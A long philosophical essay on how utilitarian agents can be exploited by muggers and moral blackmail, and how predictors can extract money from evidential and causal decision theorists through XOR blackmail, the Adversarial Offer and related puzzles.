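To allow for people who don't cooperate, Bentham turns to a theory based on the work of the philosopher Brad Hooker, under which he should follow the code of rules that would be best if the overwhelming majority internalised it. The mugger says that if the overwhelming majority internalised a code, he would too. Bentham must then assess each code as if the mugger followed it, so the best code would plausibly have Bentham pay and the mugger take the course. But the majority has not internalised this code, so the mugger will keep the money.

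This is the mugger's weakest answer. Hooker's test also depends on how hard it is to get people to internalise a code, which favours a few general rules over special ones for individual muggers. A code designed for a world with some cheats would sensibly include a rule against giving money to people known to misuse it, and Bentham could refuse on that basis. However, the code would presumably also require people to prevent serious injuries when they can do so at little cost, so the finger scheme would work again unless the code made an exception for extortion.

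### Harms that people can avoid themselves

Bentham next goes back to act utilitarianism, but no longer counts saving people from harm if they can save themselves. The mugger can save his finger by not cutting it off, so Bentham can ignore that harm and keep his money.

This fits common opinion better than counting fingers does. In *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, Lai (2026) argues that people are generally responsible for their own well-being when they can look after it without unreasonable burden, and that a mere threat can't transfer this responsibility to somebody else. Lai makes an exception for some people resisting injustice, since their circumstances may put unreasonable obstacles in their way, but the mugger faces no such obstacles.

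But he asks whether Bentham ignores only harms that people can still avoid, or also harms they could have avoided by choosing differently in the past. Bentham says he ignores only the first kind. He would save a man drowning in a pond even if the man had gone in freely.

The mugger runs an errand and returns with a third poster. He has made a "binding, unalterable arrangement" with a thug, who will cut off the mugger's finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer prevent this, so the injury counts in full and Bentham again has to choose between 2 and −990.

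Bentham could defeat this scheme by ignoring harms that people brought on themselves, but then he would have to leave the man in the pond. He might distinguish the two by their motives, since the swimmer did not go into the water to get money. But that would be another large departure from utilitarianism, because the injury is just as bad for the mugger whatever his reasons for hiring the thug.

In the end Bentham keeps his ten pounds by adding a restriction that rules out any act that would make him vulnerable to "blatant muggings, threats, or blackmail". The mugger complains that the theory is ad hoc and doesn't explain why Bentham ought to refuse. The mugger also complains that it doesn't define a mugging, and Bentham replies that he knows one when he sees one.

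The mugger has a point that a definition alone would not answer. Bazargan (2014), in *Moral Coercion*, imagines a villain who will kill fifty hostages unless you kill an innocent enemy of hers. Suppose she instead demands only ten pounds from Bentham. This is plainly blackmail, so his restriction would require him to let fifty people die to save ten pounds. If he makes an exception whenever refusing would do more harm than paying, he also has to pay the mugger to save the finger.

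### Binding oneself first

Before the mugger makes his vow, Bentham has his money, the mugger has all his fingers, and the total is 10 units. The vow rules out that outcome, so the highest total Bentham can then achieve is 2. By giving up his freedom to choose later, the mugger makes his future act a fact that Bentham has to plan around. A promise is enough if Bentham believes that the mugger keeps his promises. Hiring the thug works even if Bentham ignores anything the mugger can still prevent.

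In the swindle with the course, the mugger profits by staying free to take the course, although he does not intend to. This works because Bentham's theory here depends on what the mugger could do. When the theory depends on what he would do, he binds himself instead.

Bazargan calls this kind of tactic "hacking" someone's aims, which means putting a person in a position where she would achieve her goals better if she didn't have them. Bentham wants to increase total utility. If he didn't, the mugger would have had no reason to make the vow, and the total would have stayed at 10.

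A manipulator can do this without making a demand. In another of Bazargan's cases, a villain on a rooftop has no clear shot at her enemy in the alley below. She throws a bomb towards thirty children, guessing that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only direction that will save them, towards her enemy. The passer-by can't refuse to negotiate, because the villain hasn't asked for anything.

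### Victims who are not utilitarians

The passer-by need not be a utilitarian either. In *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, Keller (2018) uses "moral blackmail" to mean forcing people to do something by making every alternative morally unacceptable. People with a duty to look after others are especially vulnerable to it.

Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, adapts two of Keller's examples of moral blackmail. In one, a dog owner wants to go on holiday, but an acquaintance refuses to take the dog. The owner leaves it on the acquaintance's doorstep, knowing that the acquaintance thinks it wrong to let a dog die. In the other, an official announces a pay cut for teachers just before the exams, when he knows they will be least willing to abandon their students by going on strike. Bentham could therefore give up utilitarianism and still be open to moral blackmail, though he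 would be harder to move with threats of self-harm.

Lai also distinguishes moral blackmail from legitimate pressure by whether it creates a duty where there was none. In Queensland, activists locked themselves to railway tracks to stop trains carrying coal for export. Lai assumes that the mining company already had a duty to stop exporting coal, so the activists only gave it a further reason to do so. This distinction gives Bentham part of the definition he lacked, because before the vow he had no duty to give the mugger ten pounds. But it doesn't entitle him to refuse, since Lai thinks that victims of moral blackmail still have to do what morality demands, however unfair that is.

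Governments face a version of this problem. *Can States Resist Migration Blackmail While Protecting Migrants?* (Sharp, 2025) describes how Belarus encouraged migrants to travel through its territory to Poland, Latvia and Lithuania in 2021, probably in part to get the European Union to lift sanctions. The pressure came largely from European fears about migration, but the target states also had duties to protect many of the people arriving. They responded by suspending asylum procedures and forcing people back across the border. By early 2025, monitors had documented 88 deaths on the Poland-Belarus border.

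Sharp argues that closing the border was wrong, because the migrants' need for protection outweighs a state's interest in avoiding blackmail. Poland could have let people in without agreeing to lift sanctions, whereas Bentham can save the finger only by giving the mugger what he wants.

### Precedent, secrecy and the missing pin

Before he pays for the first time, Bentham worries that paying will encourage copycats. The mugger promises to keep the payment secret. When Bentham still hesitates, the mugger raises the stakes to two fingers.

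With the figures above, paying is better than refusing by 992 units when one finger is at stake. If each copycat also got £10, at a loss of 8 units, refusing would be better only if there were more than 124 copycats, or more than 249 with two fingers at stake. But a copycat whose victim refused might lose a finger, and one such case would outweigh the benefit of Bentham's payment.

In the dialogue, the mugger tries his scheme on other people who call themselves act utilitarians. Some of them refuse, so he cuts off his fingers and has to have them sewn back on. His promise of secrecy had not ruled out repeating the scheme himself. If Bentham had foreseen this, he might have had good utilitarian grounds for refusing. But the mugger, who keeps his promises, could then have promised never to try the scheme again.

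A utilitarian can also object to making such decisions case by case. *Naive vs Prudent Utilitarianism* calls it "clearly daft" to habitually act on crude sums of immediate consequences, and denies that any sound utilitarian recommends doing so. A firm habit of refusing muggers might well produce more utility over a lifetime. However, if the vow is sincere and the payment would have no further effects, refusing would still lead to the loss of a finger, and act utilitarianism implies that Bentham ought to pay.

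Hiding the pin counters the scheme at an earlier stage. If the mugger values his finger at 1,000 units and the money at 2, the vow is worth making only if he is more than 99.8% sure that his victim will pay. If just one in a hundred people with utilitarian pins would refuse, he would lose an average of about 8 units per attempt. A few hypocrites could make the scheme unprofitable, though a mugger who threatened someone else's finger would not have this problem.

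Taking off the pin does not help Bentham at the second meeting, because the mugger already knows him and Bentham explains each new theory aloud. The mugger designs the course swindle after hearing about Bentham's rule utilitarianism, and hires the thug only after checking which harms Bentham ignores. Bentham would have done better to say nothing, although a utilitarian who keeps quiet also gives up the chance to persuade others. Silence would protect him only if the mugger had no other way to predict what he would do.

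## How a predictor's letter makes evidential decision theory pay

Bentham's mugger learns his victim's decision rule by talking to him. A predictor doesn't need to talk to her victim, and if he follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she doesn't need to threaten him either. She can get him to pay by sending a truthful letter about something neither of them can change.

*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) describes a version that Fallenstein devised with Nate Soares for an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who has read its source code asks it by email for $100 million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) calls this Evidential Blackmail. The better-known version, about termites, comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017). That paper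 calls it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

### The letter

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the homeowner would do if she got a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

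1. The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
2. The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter sets out this rule but does not reveal which statement is true. If the predictor never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

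Yudkowsky objects to the name because people don't normally call this blackmail. A blackmailer threatens to make things worse for someone who refuses, as Bentham's mugger does. The predictor did not put the termites in the house, and she will do nothing to a homeowner who throws the letter away.

### With the letter in hand

For an EDT agent, the letter rules out two of the four possibilities. If she pays, she must be the homeowner without termites, and if she refuses, she must be the one with them:

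EU(pay) = −$1,000

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000

She pays, and is relieved to learn that her house is sound.

A CDT agent reasons that paying has no effect on termites. If her credence that she has them is p, then:

EU(pay) = −$1,000,000 × p − $1,000

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × p

Refusing leaves her $1,000 better off whatever p is. If she knows that she never pays, she can infer from the letter that she has termites and spend the $1,000 on an exterminator. An FDT agent also refuses.

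Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent reaches the right answer by odd reasoning. Suppose she has termites and someone asks what would have happened if she had paid. She will say that she would still have had the letter and the termites, which implies that a predictor who never errs would have made an error.

The scheme doesn't need a perfect predictor. Let q be the chance of termites before any letter arrives, and r the chance that the predictor forecasts the homeowner's choice correctly, whichever choice it is. By Bayes' rule:

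P(termites | letter, pay) = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r]

P(termites | letter, refuse) = qr / [qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

The most an EDT agent will pay is the difference between these two probabilities multiplied by $1,000,000. If q is 1%, the figures are:

| Predictor's accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
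| 99% | 0.01% | 50% | about $499,900 |
| 52% | 0.92% | 1.08% | about $1,590 |
| 51% | 0.96% | 1.04% | about $790 |

So a predictor who is right 52% of the time can collect her $1,000, and one who is right 99% of the time could ask for several hundred times as much.

### What it costs to be a payer

The EDT agent's calculation starts from the letter. The two dispositions look different if one counts every homeowner, including those who never hear from the predictor. With a perfect predictor, the average losses are:

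Payers: $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q)

Refusers: $1,000,000q

At a termite risk of 1%, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. Both groups get termites equally often, but payers also hand over $1,000 whenever their house has none.

The gap is much wider in the share-trading version. An agent that would pay loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million on average. One that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. The researcher can ask a payer for money only when there is no scandal, and a scandal is so unlikely that she almost always collects the $100 million.

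In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous correspondent of Soares found this puzzling. The correspondent suggests that the best plan at the outset is never to pay, but that the best plan after receiving a letter is to pay, since paying then seems to guarantee a house without termites.

Soares rejects the second half. Because the predictor is accurate, a homeowner who would refuse to pay gets the letter only if she has termites, and one who would pay gets it only if she doesn't. The chance of termites is the same either way, so paying the $1,000 changes only the circumstances in which the letter comes. He thinks this remains true after she receives the letter.

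The predictor can repeat the scheme, but an EDT agent eventually stops paying for news about the same termites. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and her errors are independent. After paying once, the homeowner's credence that she has termites falls to about 1 in 10,000. Refusing a second letter would raise it to about 1%, which is worth $10,000 to avoid, so she pays again. That payment lowers her credence to about one in a million. Refusing a third letter would raise it only to about 1 in 10,000, which is worth about $100 to avoid, so she refuses, and the predictor has to wait for a new rumour.

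### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the complaint this way: EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. The homeowner who pays fits this description, because paying gives her good news about her house but leaves her $1,000 poorer.

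Richard Jeffrey, an early proponent of EDT, saw nothing wrong with choosing acts for their news value. In a passage that Gallow quotes, he wrote that there is no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, "for you make the news". Usually he is right. Someone who works harder in order to hear that she has been promoted gets the news by earning the promotion. But the homeowner's choice doesn't affect whether she has termites.

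The older example of the problem is the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Ellery Eells defended EDT with the tickle defence. The agent can feel her desire to smoke, and that desire is already evidence of the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, smoking is no further evidence, so she may as well smoke.

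Soares and Levinstein prefer the letter to the lesion partly because they think the tickle defence does not work against it. The predictor forecasts what the homeowner will do, so even a homeowner who knows all her desires learns something more from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she knows she is going to pay. She would stop only if she were certain that she would refuse, because the EDT formula divides by her credence in paying, and a credence of zero leaves the value of paying undefined.

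A manipulator might also control an EDT agent by telling it things about itself. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, in which case it will need a check-up costing $1,000. If an EDT agent believes that it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, it expects a net loss of $900 from taking the $100, so it takes the $1 and its belief is correct. A CDT agent with the same belief takes the $100, which makes the belief false.

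### Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Lewis's accusation against EDT was right but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong case for it. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two, and some theories recommend one box for reasons unrelated to getting good news. Cohesive decision theory, for example, roughly tells people to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the start of their lives. Before any prediction, they would have wanted to commit to taking one box, since this would make the predictor likely to fill that box. So recommending one box isn't enough to show that a theory behaves like an ostrich.

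Their replacement, Torture, has no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell with a coloured light. In each round, the light shows green 90% of the time on heads and red 90% of the time on tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later round shows red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

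If John is someone who refuses, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself in the first. Or he may have seen green in the first round, so that the green and red lights cancel out and his chance of torture is 50%. As long as he isn't certain this is the first round, his credence in torture given that he pays is between 50% and 90%. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so as an EDT agent he pays.

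The exact figure depends on how he should divide his credence between the two rounds, which is a disputed question. On one minority view, seeing red now tells him only that he sees red at least once, and paying then brings no good news at all. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin toss, which makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other. John can then never have the same experience twice, and the main theories agree on the answer. If 2,000 prisoners go through this version, half of whom will be tortured, their calculation works out as follows:

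| | All refuse | All pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners tortured | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prisoners who see a dim red light | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Of these, number tortured | 900 | 945 |
| Chance of torture, given a dim red light | 90% | 86.7% |

Paying saves nobody from torture. It means that more people who will go free see red lights, which makes each red light a less reliable sign of torture. The captors could also charge far more than a dollar. If John would pay $1,000,000 to escape certain torture, and values smaller reductions in the risk proportionally, he will pay up to about $17,000 each time he sees red, even taking into account that he will usually pay twice.

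They compare this to a company that warns people the day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Each warning would be less worrying, but customers would have just as many migraines. An EDT agent would not buy the false warnings for the future, because buying them now does not make migraines less likely. But when a warning arrives, the agent would be glad to learn that it had bought them in the past. John pays for the same reason, since paying now is evidence that he paid before.

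This removes one of the best arguments for EDT, which is that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. In Torture, people who follow EDT suffer just as often as everyone else and have less money.

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's charge, but less strongly, because it needs an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself. They also distinguish John from people who pay to avoid information that would spoil a later decision, as the EDT agent does when Newcomb's predictor threatens to reveal what is in the box. Avoiding the information at least improves that agent's later choice, whereas none of John's later choices depends on what he learns from the light. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

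One possible repair for EDT is ratifiability, the requirement that an agent choose only acts that still look best given that the agent has decided on them. The paper concedes that this would plausibly stop John from paying. It rejects the requirement because in some problems no act meets it.

### Choosing before the letter comes

Defenders of EDT can reply that the homeowner decided too late. Before any letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites, so an EDT agent expects to lose $10,990 with a policy of paying and $10,000 with a policy of refusing. She will therefore commit to refusing if she can.

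If the homeowner can't trust herself to refuse, she can make sure the letter never reaches her. Abram Demski, commenting on Fallenstein's post, pointed out that an EDT agent who knew of the scheme in advance would send the predictor's emails to the spam folder. With a 1% termite risk, this filter is worth $990 to the homeowner. Demski still found this an odd way to manage the news. Fallenstein agreed, but noted that CDT has a similar problem, since a CDT agent would pay, before meeting Newcomb's predictor, for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box.

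This reply protects only people who anticipate the scheme. Someone who opens the letter unprepared will pay unless she sticks to the policy she would have chosen earlier. If she does stick to it, she is no longer following EDT as usually stated, because once she has the letter, refusing is worse news than paying.

### Whether the predictor's record applies to her

Another reply questions where the homeowner gets her probabilities. The predictor's record covers people the predictor has already dealt with, but the EDT formula uses the homeowner's own credence that the forecast about *her* was correct. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) separates the two when listing the conditions for a genuine Newcomb's problem. An outside observer can measure the predictor's accuracy by counting correct predictions, and the person choosing must also accept that figure for each of her options,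 given everything she knows about herself. She may know, for example, that she lives in Paris, hated her decision theory course, or already feels inclined towards one box. If any of this should change her view of how predictable she is, the problem is not Newcomb's.

Neal sets these conditions only for Newcomb's problem, and he thinks CDT gives the right answer to it. But the homeowner can use the same distinction. Suppose she knows that the predictor bases forecasts on whether people have paid such demands before, and that she herself has always paid. Then she knows that the predictor expected her to pay, whatever she does now. When the predictor expects someone to pay, she writes only if that person has no termites. The letter is therefore evidence that the homeowner has no termites, whether or not she pays, and an EDT agent has no reason to pay. The predictor may still have an excellent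 record, because most people who have always paid go on paying.

This is the tickle defence again, with the predictor's files in place of the agent's feelings. It works when the homeowner can see how the predictor makes forecasts. If the method is hidden, she has to rely on the predictor's track record, and even slight trust in it can lead her to pay. At a termite risk of 1%, she will pay $1,000 if she thinks the predictor has at least about a 51.3% chance of being right about her.

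Neal also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and that the person could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that such doubts change what decision theories recommend, because agents start to reason as if they did not yet know which situation they were in. The predictor has to simulate the homeowner reading the letter whether or not there are termites, so reading it reveals less than it seemed to.

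An EDT agent who knows she may be a simulation might still pay, depending on how she counts readings of the letter. With a termite risk of 1% and one perfect simulation, she might treat every reading, real or simulated, as equally likely to be hers. Her chance of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so she pays. She might instead reason that some version of her was bound to read the letter, so reading it gives her no evidence about termites. The chance then stays at 1% whatever she does, and she refuses.

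### Accepting the loss

An EDT agent can also defend paying. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) argues that people make better decisions by considering what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. If the predictor is perfect, then among homeowners who open a letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. The homeowner knows she has opened a letter, so it is not foolish for her to compare herself with the others who have.

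But this comparison is awkward for anyone who also defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers make more money on average across everyone who plays Newcomb's game. Across everyone the predictor investigates, homeowners who would pay do worse on average, because their policy costs them an average of $990 each time the predictor looks into a new rumour. An evidentialist who pays therefore has to give up the appeal to overall averages and rely, as Jeffrey did, on the claim that a rational agent should prefer the act that would be better news.

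## How a predictor's bet makes causal decision theory lose money

Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) throws the termite letter away, because paying would not affect whether there are termites. But a predictor can still get his money by selling him something.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a sale they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. So if she expected him to buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she expected him to buy neither, both do. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

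Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty:

Expected gain = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A buyer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) does this sum and declines.

A CDT buyer reasons that his choice can't change what is in the boxes, so he uses the credences he has before choosing. Let p₁ be his credence that she expected him to take the first box, and p₂ his credence that she expected him to take the second. Then:

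P(money in first box) = 1 − p₁

P(money in second box) = 1 − p₂

She expected him to take one box at most, so p₁ and p₂ add up to no more than 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or less. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3:

Expected gain from the better box ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys that box. Once he has paid, his own choice becomes part of his evidence, so he now agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and wishes he had bought the other one.

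### A slight edge is enough

The seller can make a profit with any accuracy above 50%, even if it is below 75%, by adjusting the prize. She could reach 50% by tossing a coin, since a CDT buyer always takes one of the two boxes. Suppose she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in the box she expects him to leave. He thinks the better box is worth at least $1.01, so he buys it for $1. The box he takes is worth about $0.99 on average, so she makes about a cent per sale.

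Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If a third of those rounds were draws, it won about 41% of all rounds and lost about 26%.

Suppose the program's owner pays a player $1.20 for each win and collects $1 for each loss. The player loses about 10 cents a round on average. But whatever he believes the program will throw, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to 20 cents, so the best of the three always looks worth at least a third of that, or nearly 7 cents. A CDT player therefore keeps playing, even if he knows the program's record.

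The argument assumes that the buyer cares only about the average amount of money he makes, and that he has no way of choosing at random that the seller can't foresee. It also assumes he accepts that the seller's accuracy applies to him, which he could question, as could the homeowner with the termite letter. The seller has to predict well enough to make a profit, but she doesn't need to know more than the buyer does when they trade, because someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to her closed.

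### Paying not to play

A CDT buyer may be lucky and find $3 in his box. In a second version of the sale, he loses money for certain.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she won't offer them. He can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, and she has made no prediction about whether he will pay the fee.

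He could refuse the fee on Monday and the boxes on Tuesday, and lose nothing. But he knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as he would anyone else's, and expects it to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 fee to avoid it.

This is a Dutch book, a set of deals the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The seller would make 5 cents more on average if the agent refused to pay the fee, but she takes no risk when he pays it. He is willing to pay because he foresees his purchase on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

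### Deliberating until the credences settle

Some defenders of CDT say the buyer has acted too soon. If he is inclined to take the first box, that inclination is evidence that the seller expected him to take it, and he should use that evidence before he chooses. The causal decision theorist James Joyce argued in 2012 that agents in unstable problems should keep revising their credences until they have used all their evidence about what their acts would cause.

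Suppose the buyer is nearly sure he will take the first box. He should then think that box is about 75% likely to be empty, so the second looks better. As he becomes more inclined to take the second, the first looks more attractive. If he treats the boxes alike, he stops wavering when he thinks he is equally likely to take either.

At that point each box still has at least an even chance of holding $3, so he still expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying. He is indifferent between the boxes but has no reason to decline. Whether he loses money depends on what breaks the tie. If the seller can foresee only that he will be undecided, she has to guess which box he will take, and he makes a profit on average. If she can predict his eventual choice with the assumed 75% accuracy, he loses $0.25 on average.

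Requiring his choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once he has decided on it, doesn't help either. If he decides on one box, the other looks better. If he decides to buy nothing, the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes, so buying looks better.

Neal argues that a person who deliberates in this way is unpredictable. He considers a related problem in which someone can change a provisional choice by pressing a button, until a hidden timer makes it final. Under one way of applying CDT, each choice makes the alternative look better, so the person keeps pressing. The final choice depends on exactly when they press, which passing thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair can affect. A predictor would have to simulate the person's mind in detail to do well. Neal concludes that forbidding random choice in such a problem amounts to forbidding CDT, and suggests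 investigating whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer.

This could protect a buyer who kept switching until a deadline he couldn't foresee, but not one who changed his mind a few times and then took the box on the left. Most rock-paper-scissors players also fail to be unpredictable, even though they have good reason to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict its choice perfectly. By Neal's reasoning, such a program could not be following CDT, a conclusion they find unsatisfactory.

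### Tossing a coin

The buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller expected him to take one of the boxes, he would find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average.

However, CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin. By his own estimate, tossing it is worth the average of the two boxes, and the better box is worth at least that much. If the boxes look equally good, he may toss the coin, but he may also break the tie by alphabetical order, which the seller can predict.

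The problem is worse if the buyer has to pay for the coin, say 10 cents to rent one. Renting it would turn an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 40 cents, but a CDT buyer refuses because one of the boxes always looks better to him than paying for the coin.

In Dicing with Death, Ahmed's 2014 counterexample to CDT, the predictor is Death, and the agent can pay for a device that makes a random choice. Lu defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death* by questioning Death's uncanny predictive powers and the costly device. The Adversarial Offer needs a much weaker predictor, so doubts about uncanny powers carry less weight against it.

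The seller can also punish random choice by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin before he picks one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT buyer chooses without one and buys a box for the original reason. A coin therefore protects him only if he chooses to use it and can hide it from the seller.

### Changing the theory

One revision of CDT makes the buyer decline. It gives him a range of credences about each box instead of a single one, and he judges each option by the credence that makes it look worst. If his credence that a given box holds money runs from 25% to 75%, each box has a worst-case value of $0.75, which is less than its $1 price, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that looks better on every credence.

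Borchert (2023) discusses imprecise credences for a similar problem, the Frustrater, and thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial Offer. In the Frustrater, an envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. The predictor puts all $100 in B if she expects the agent to take A, and all of it in A if she expects him to take B. If she expects him to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box. The boxes' expected values always add up to $100, so a CDT agent values at least one of them at $50 or more and takes a box instead of the envelope. If the predictor is nearly perfect, the agent gets almost nothing.

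Many people think it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to take the envelope here. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to justify both choices.

The worst-case rule protects the buyer from the seller, but it also makes him turn down some good deals from honest people. Suppose a friend who has made no prediction hides $3 in one of two boxes, and the buyer has no idea which. If his credences again range from 25% to 75%, he refuses to pay a dollar for either box, although buying one chosen by a coin toss would earn him 50 cents on average.

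Under another revision, the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. Buying nothing is better than paying the fee, so he refuses the fee and avoids the sure loss. But the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so on Monday CDT still favours a plan to buy a box, and he loses 25 cents on average.

To prevent that loss too, the plan would have to be made before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out an odd consequence of adopting plans from before the first decision in a problem. If someone decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and a predictor examined him on Friday, he would take one box in Newcomb's problem on Saturday, but he would take both if he hadn't faced the peppermint decision.

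### Whether the loss shows a fault

A defender of causal decision theory could accept the loss as a consequence of facing a predictor. Two-boxers say something like this about Newcomb's problem, where they end up poorer because their boxes held less money. This defence doesn't fit the Adversarial Offer, because the boxes always contain at least $3 in total and the buyer can keep all his money by declining to buy. The seller also responds only to what she expects him to buy, so anyone she predicts equally well would do just as badly by buying a box, whatever theory they followed.

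The loss is easier to excuse in the two-stage version. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post defending CDT, argues that an agent should treat his future acts like another person's, since he controls only what he does now. Two people who each do the best they can may end up worse off than if both had acted differently, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The same can happen to one person who acts at two times.

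In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer rejects CDT but accepts this excuse in a case adapted from Ahmed. A clear box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a bill for $50 if she expected him to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on the prediction. He can bet that it was right, and win $25 or lose $75, or bet that it was wrong, and win $75 or lose $25.

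| Agent's two choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, then bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose she is right 90% of the time, so the agent knows he will bet that she was right. If he starts with even credences about the opaque box, taking only that box is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25. Taking both is worth −$15, so he takes both and loses $15 for certain, although the second row would have guaranteed him $25. Spencer thinks both choices are rational because each has the higher expected value when the agent makes it, whatever he does at the other stage. Spencer concludes that a series of rational choices can lead to a sure loss.

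In this case, CDT can also do better than Spencer's agent. If the agent's credence that the box contains a bill is below 45%, he takes only the opaque box, which makes him more confident that it contains $50. He then expects to make $55. The blog post favours a version of CDT that chooses the best stable outcome, which here would be this one. The Adversarial Offer has no stable outcome for him to choose.

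Spencer's defence also doesn't work for every loss of this kind. In his own counterexample, Two Rooms, an agent can take $35 in one room or face the Frustrater in another, where he can choose either of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A CDT agent takes the $35 because he knows that in the other room he would pick a box and probably find it empty, even though he could have gone in and taken the envelope. His earlier and later preferences don't conflict. If he thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, he values either box at $50 throughout, so every plan in the second room looks better than $35.

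The same is true of Monday's fee. On both days, before the buyer chooses, at least one plan to buy a box is worth 50 cents or more under CDT, a plan to buy nothing is worth zero, and paying the fee is worth −20 cents. He pays the fee even though it ranks last on both days. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view. By contrast, a CDT agent who would commit to one box before Newcomb's prediction but take two afterwards can no longer influence the prediction once it has been made.

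Spencer thinks the agent is right to avoid the second room, given how he would choose there. But Spencer faults him for being disposed to choose that way, because a rational agent doesn't need to protect himself from his own decision rule.

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, is more willing to accept such losses. In his example, a predictor fills three boxes so that whichever one the agent takes is worth nothing on average. But when a CDT agent chooses between two of the boxes, B looks $70 better than A, C looks $70 better than B, and A looks $70 better than C. If a manipulator first asks whether he wants A, he takes it, because if he refused he would then choose C over B, and A looks better than C. If she first asks about B, he takes B for a similar reason. He would therefore pay her $60 to ask about B first, and get nothing for it on average.

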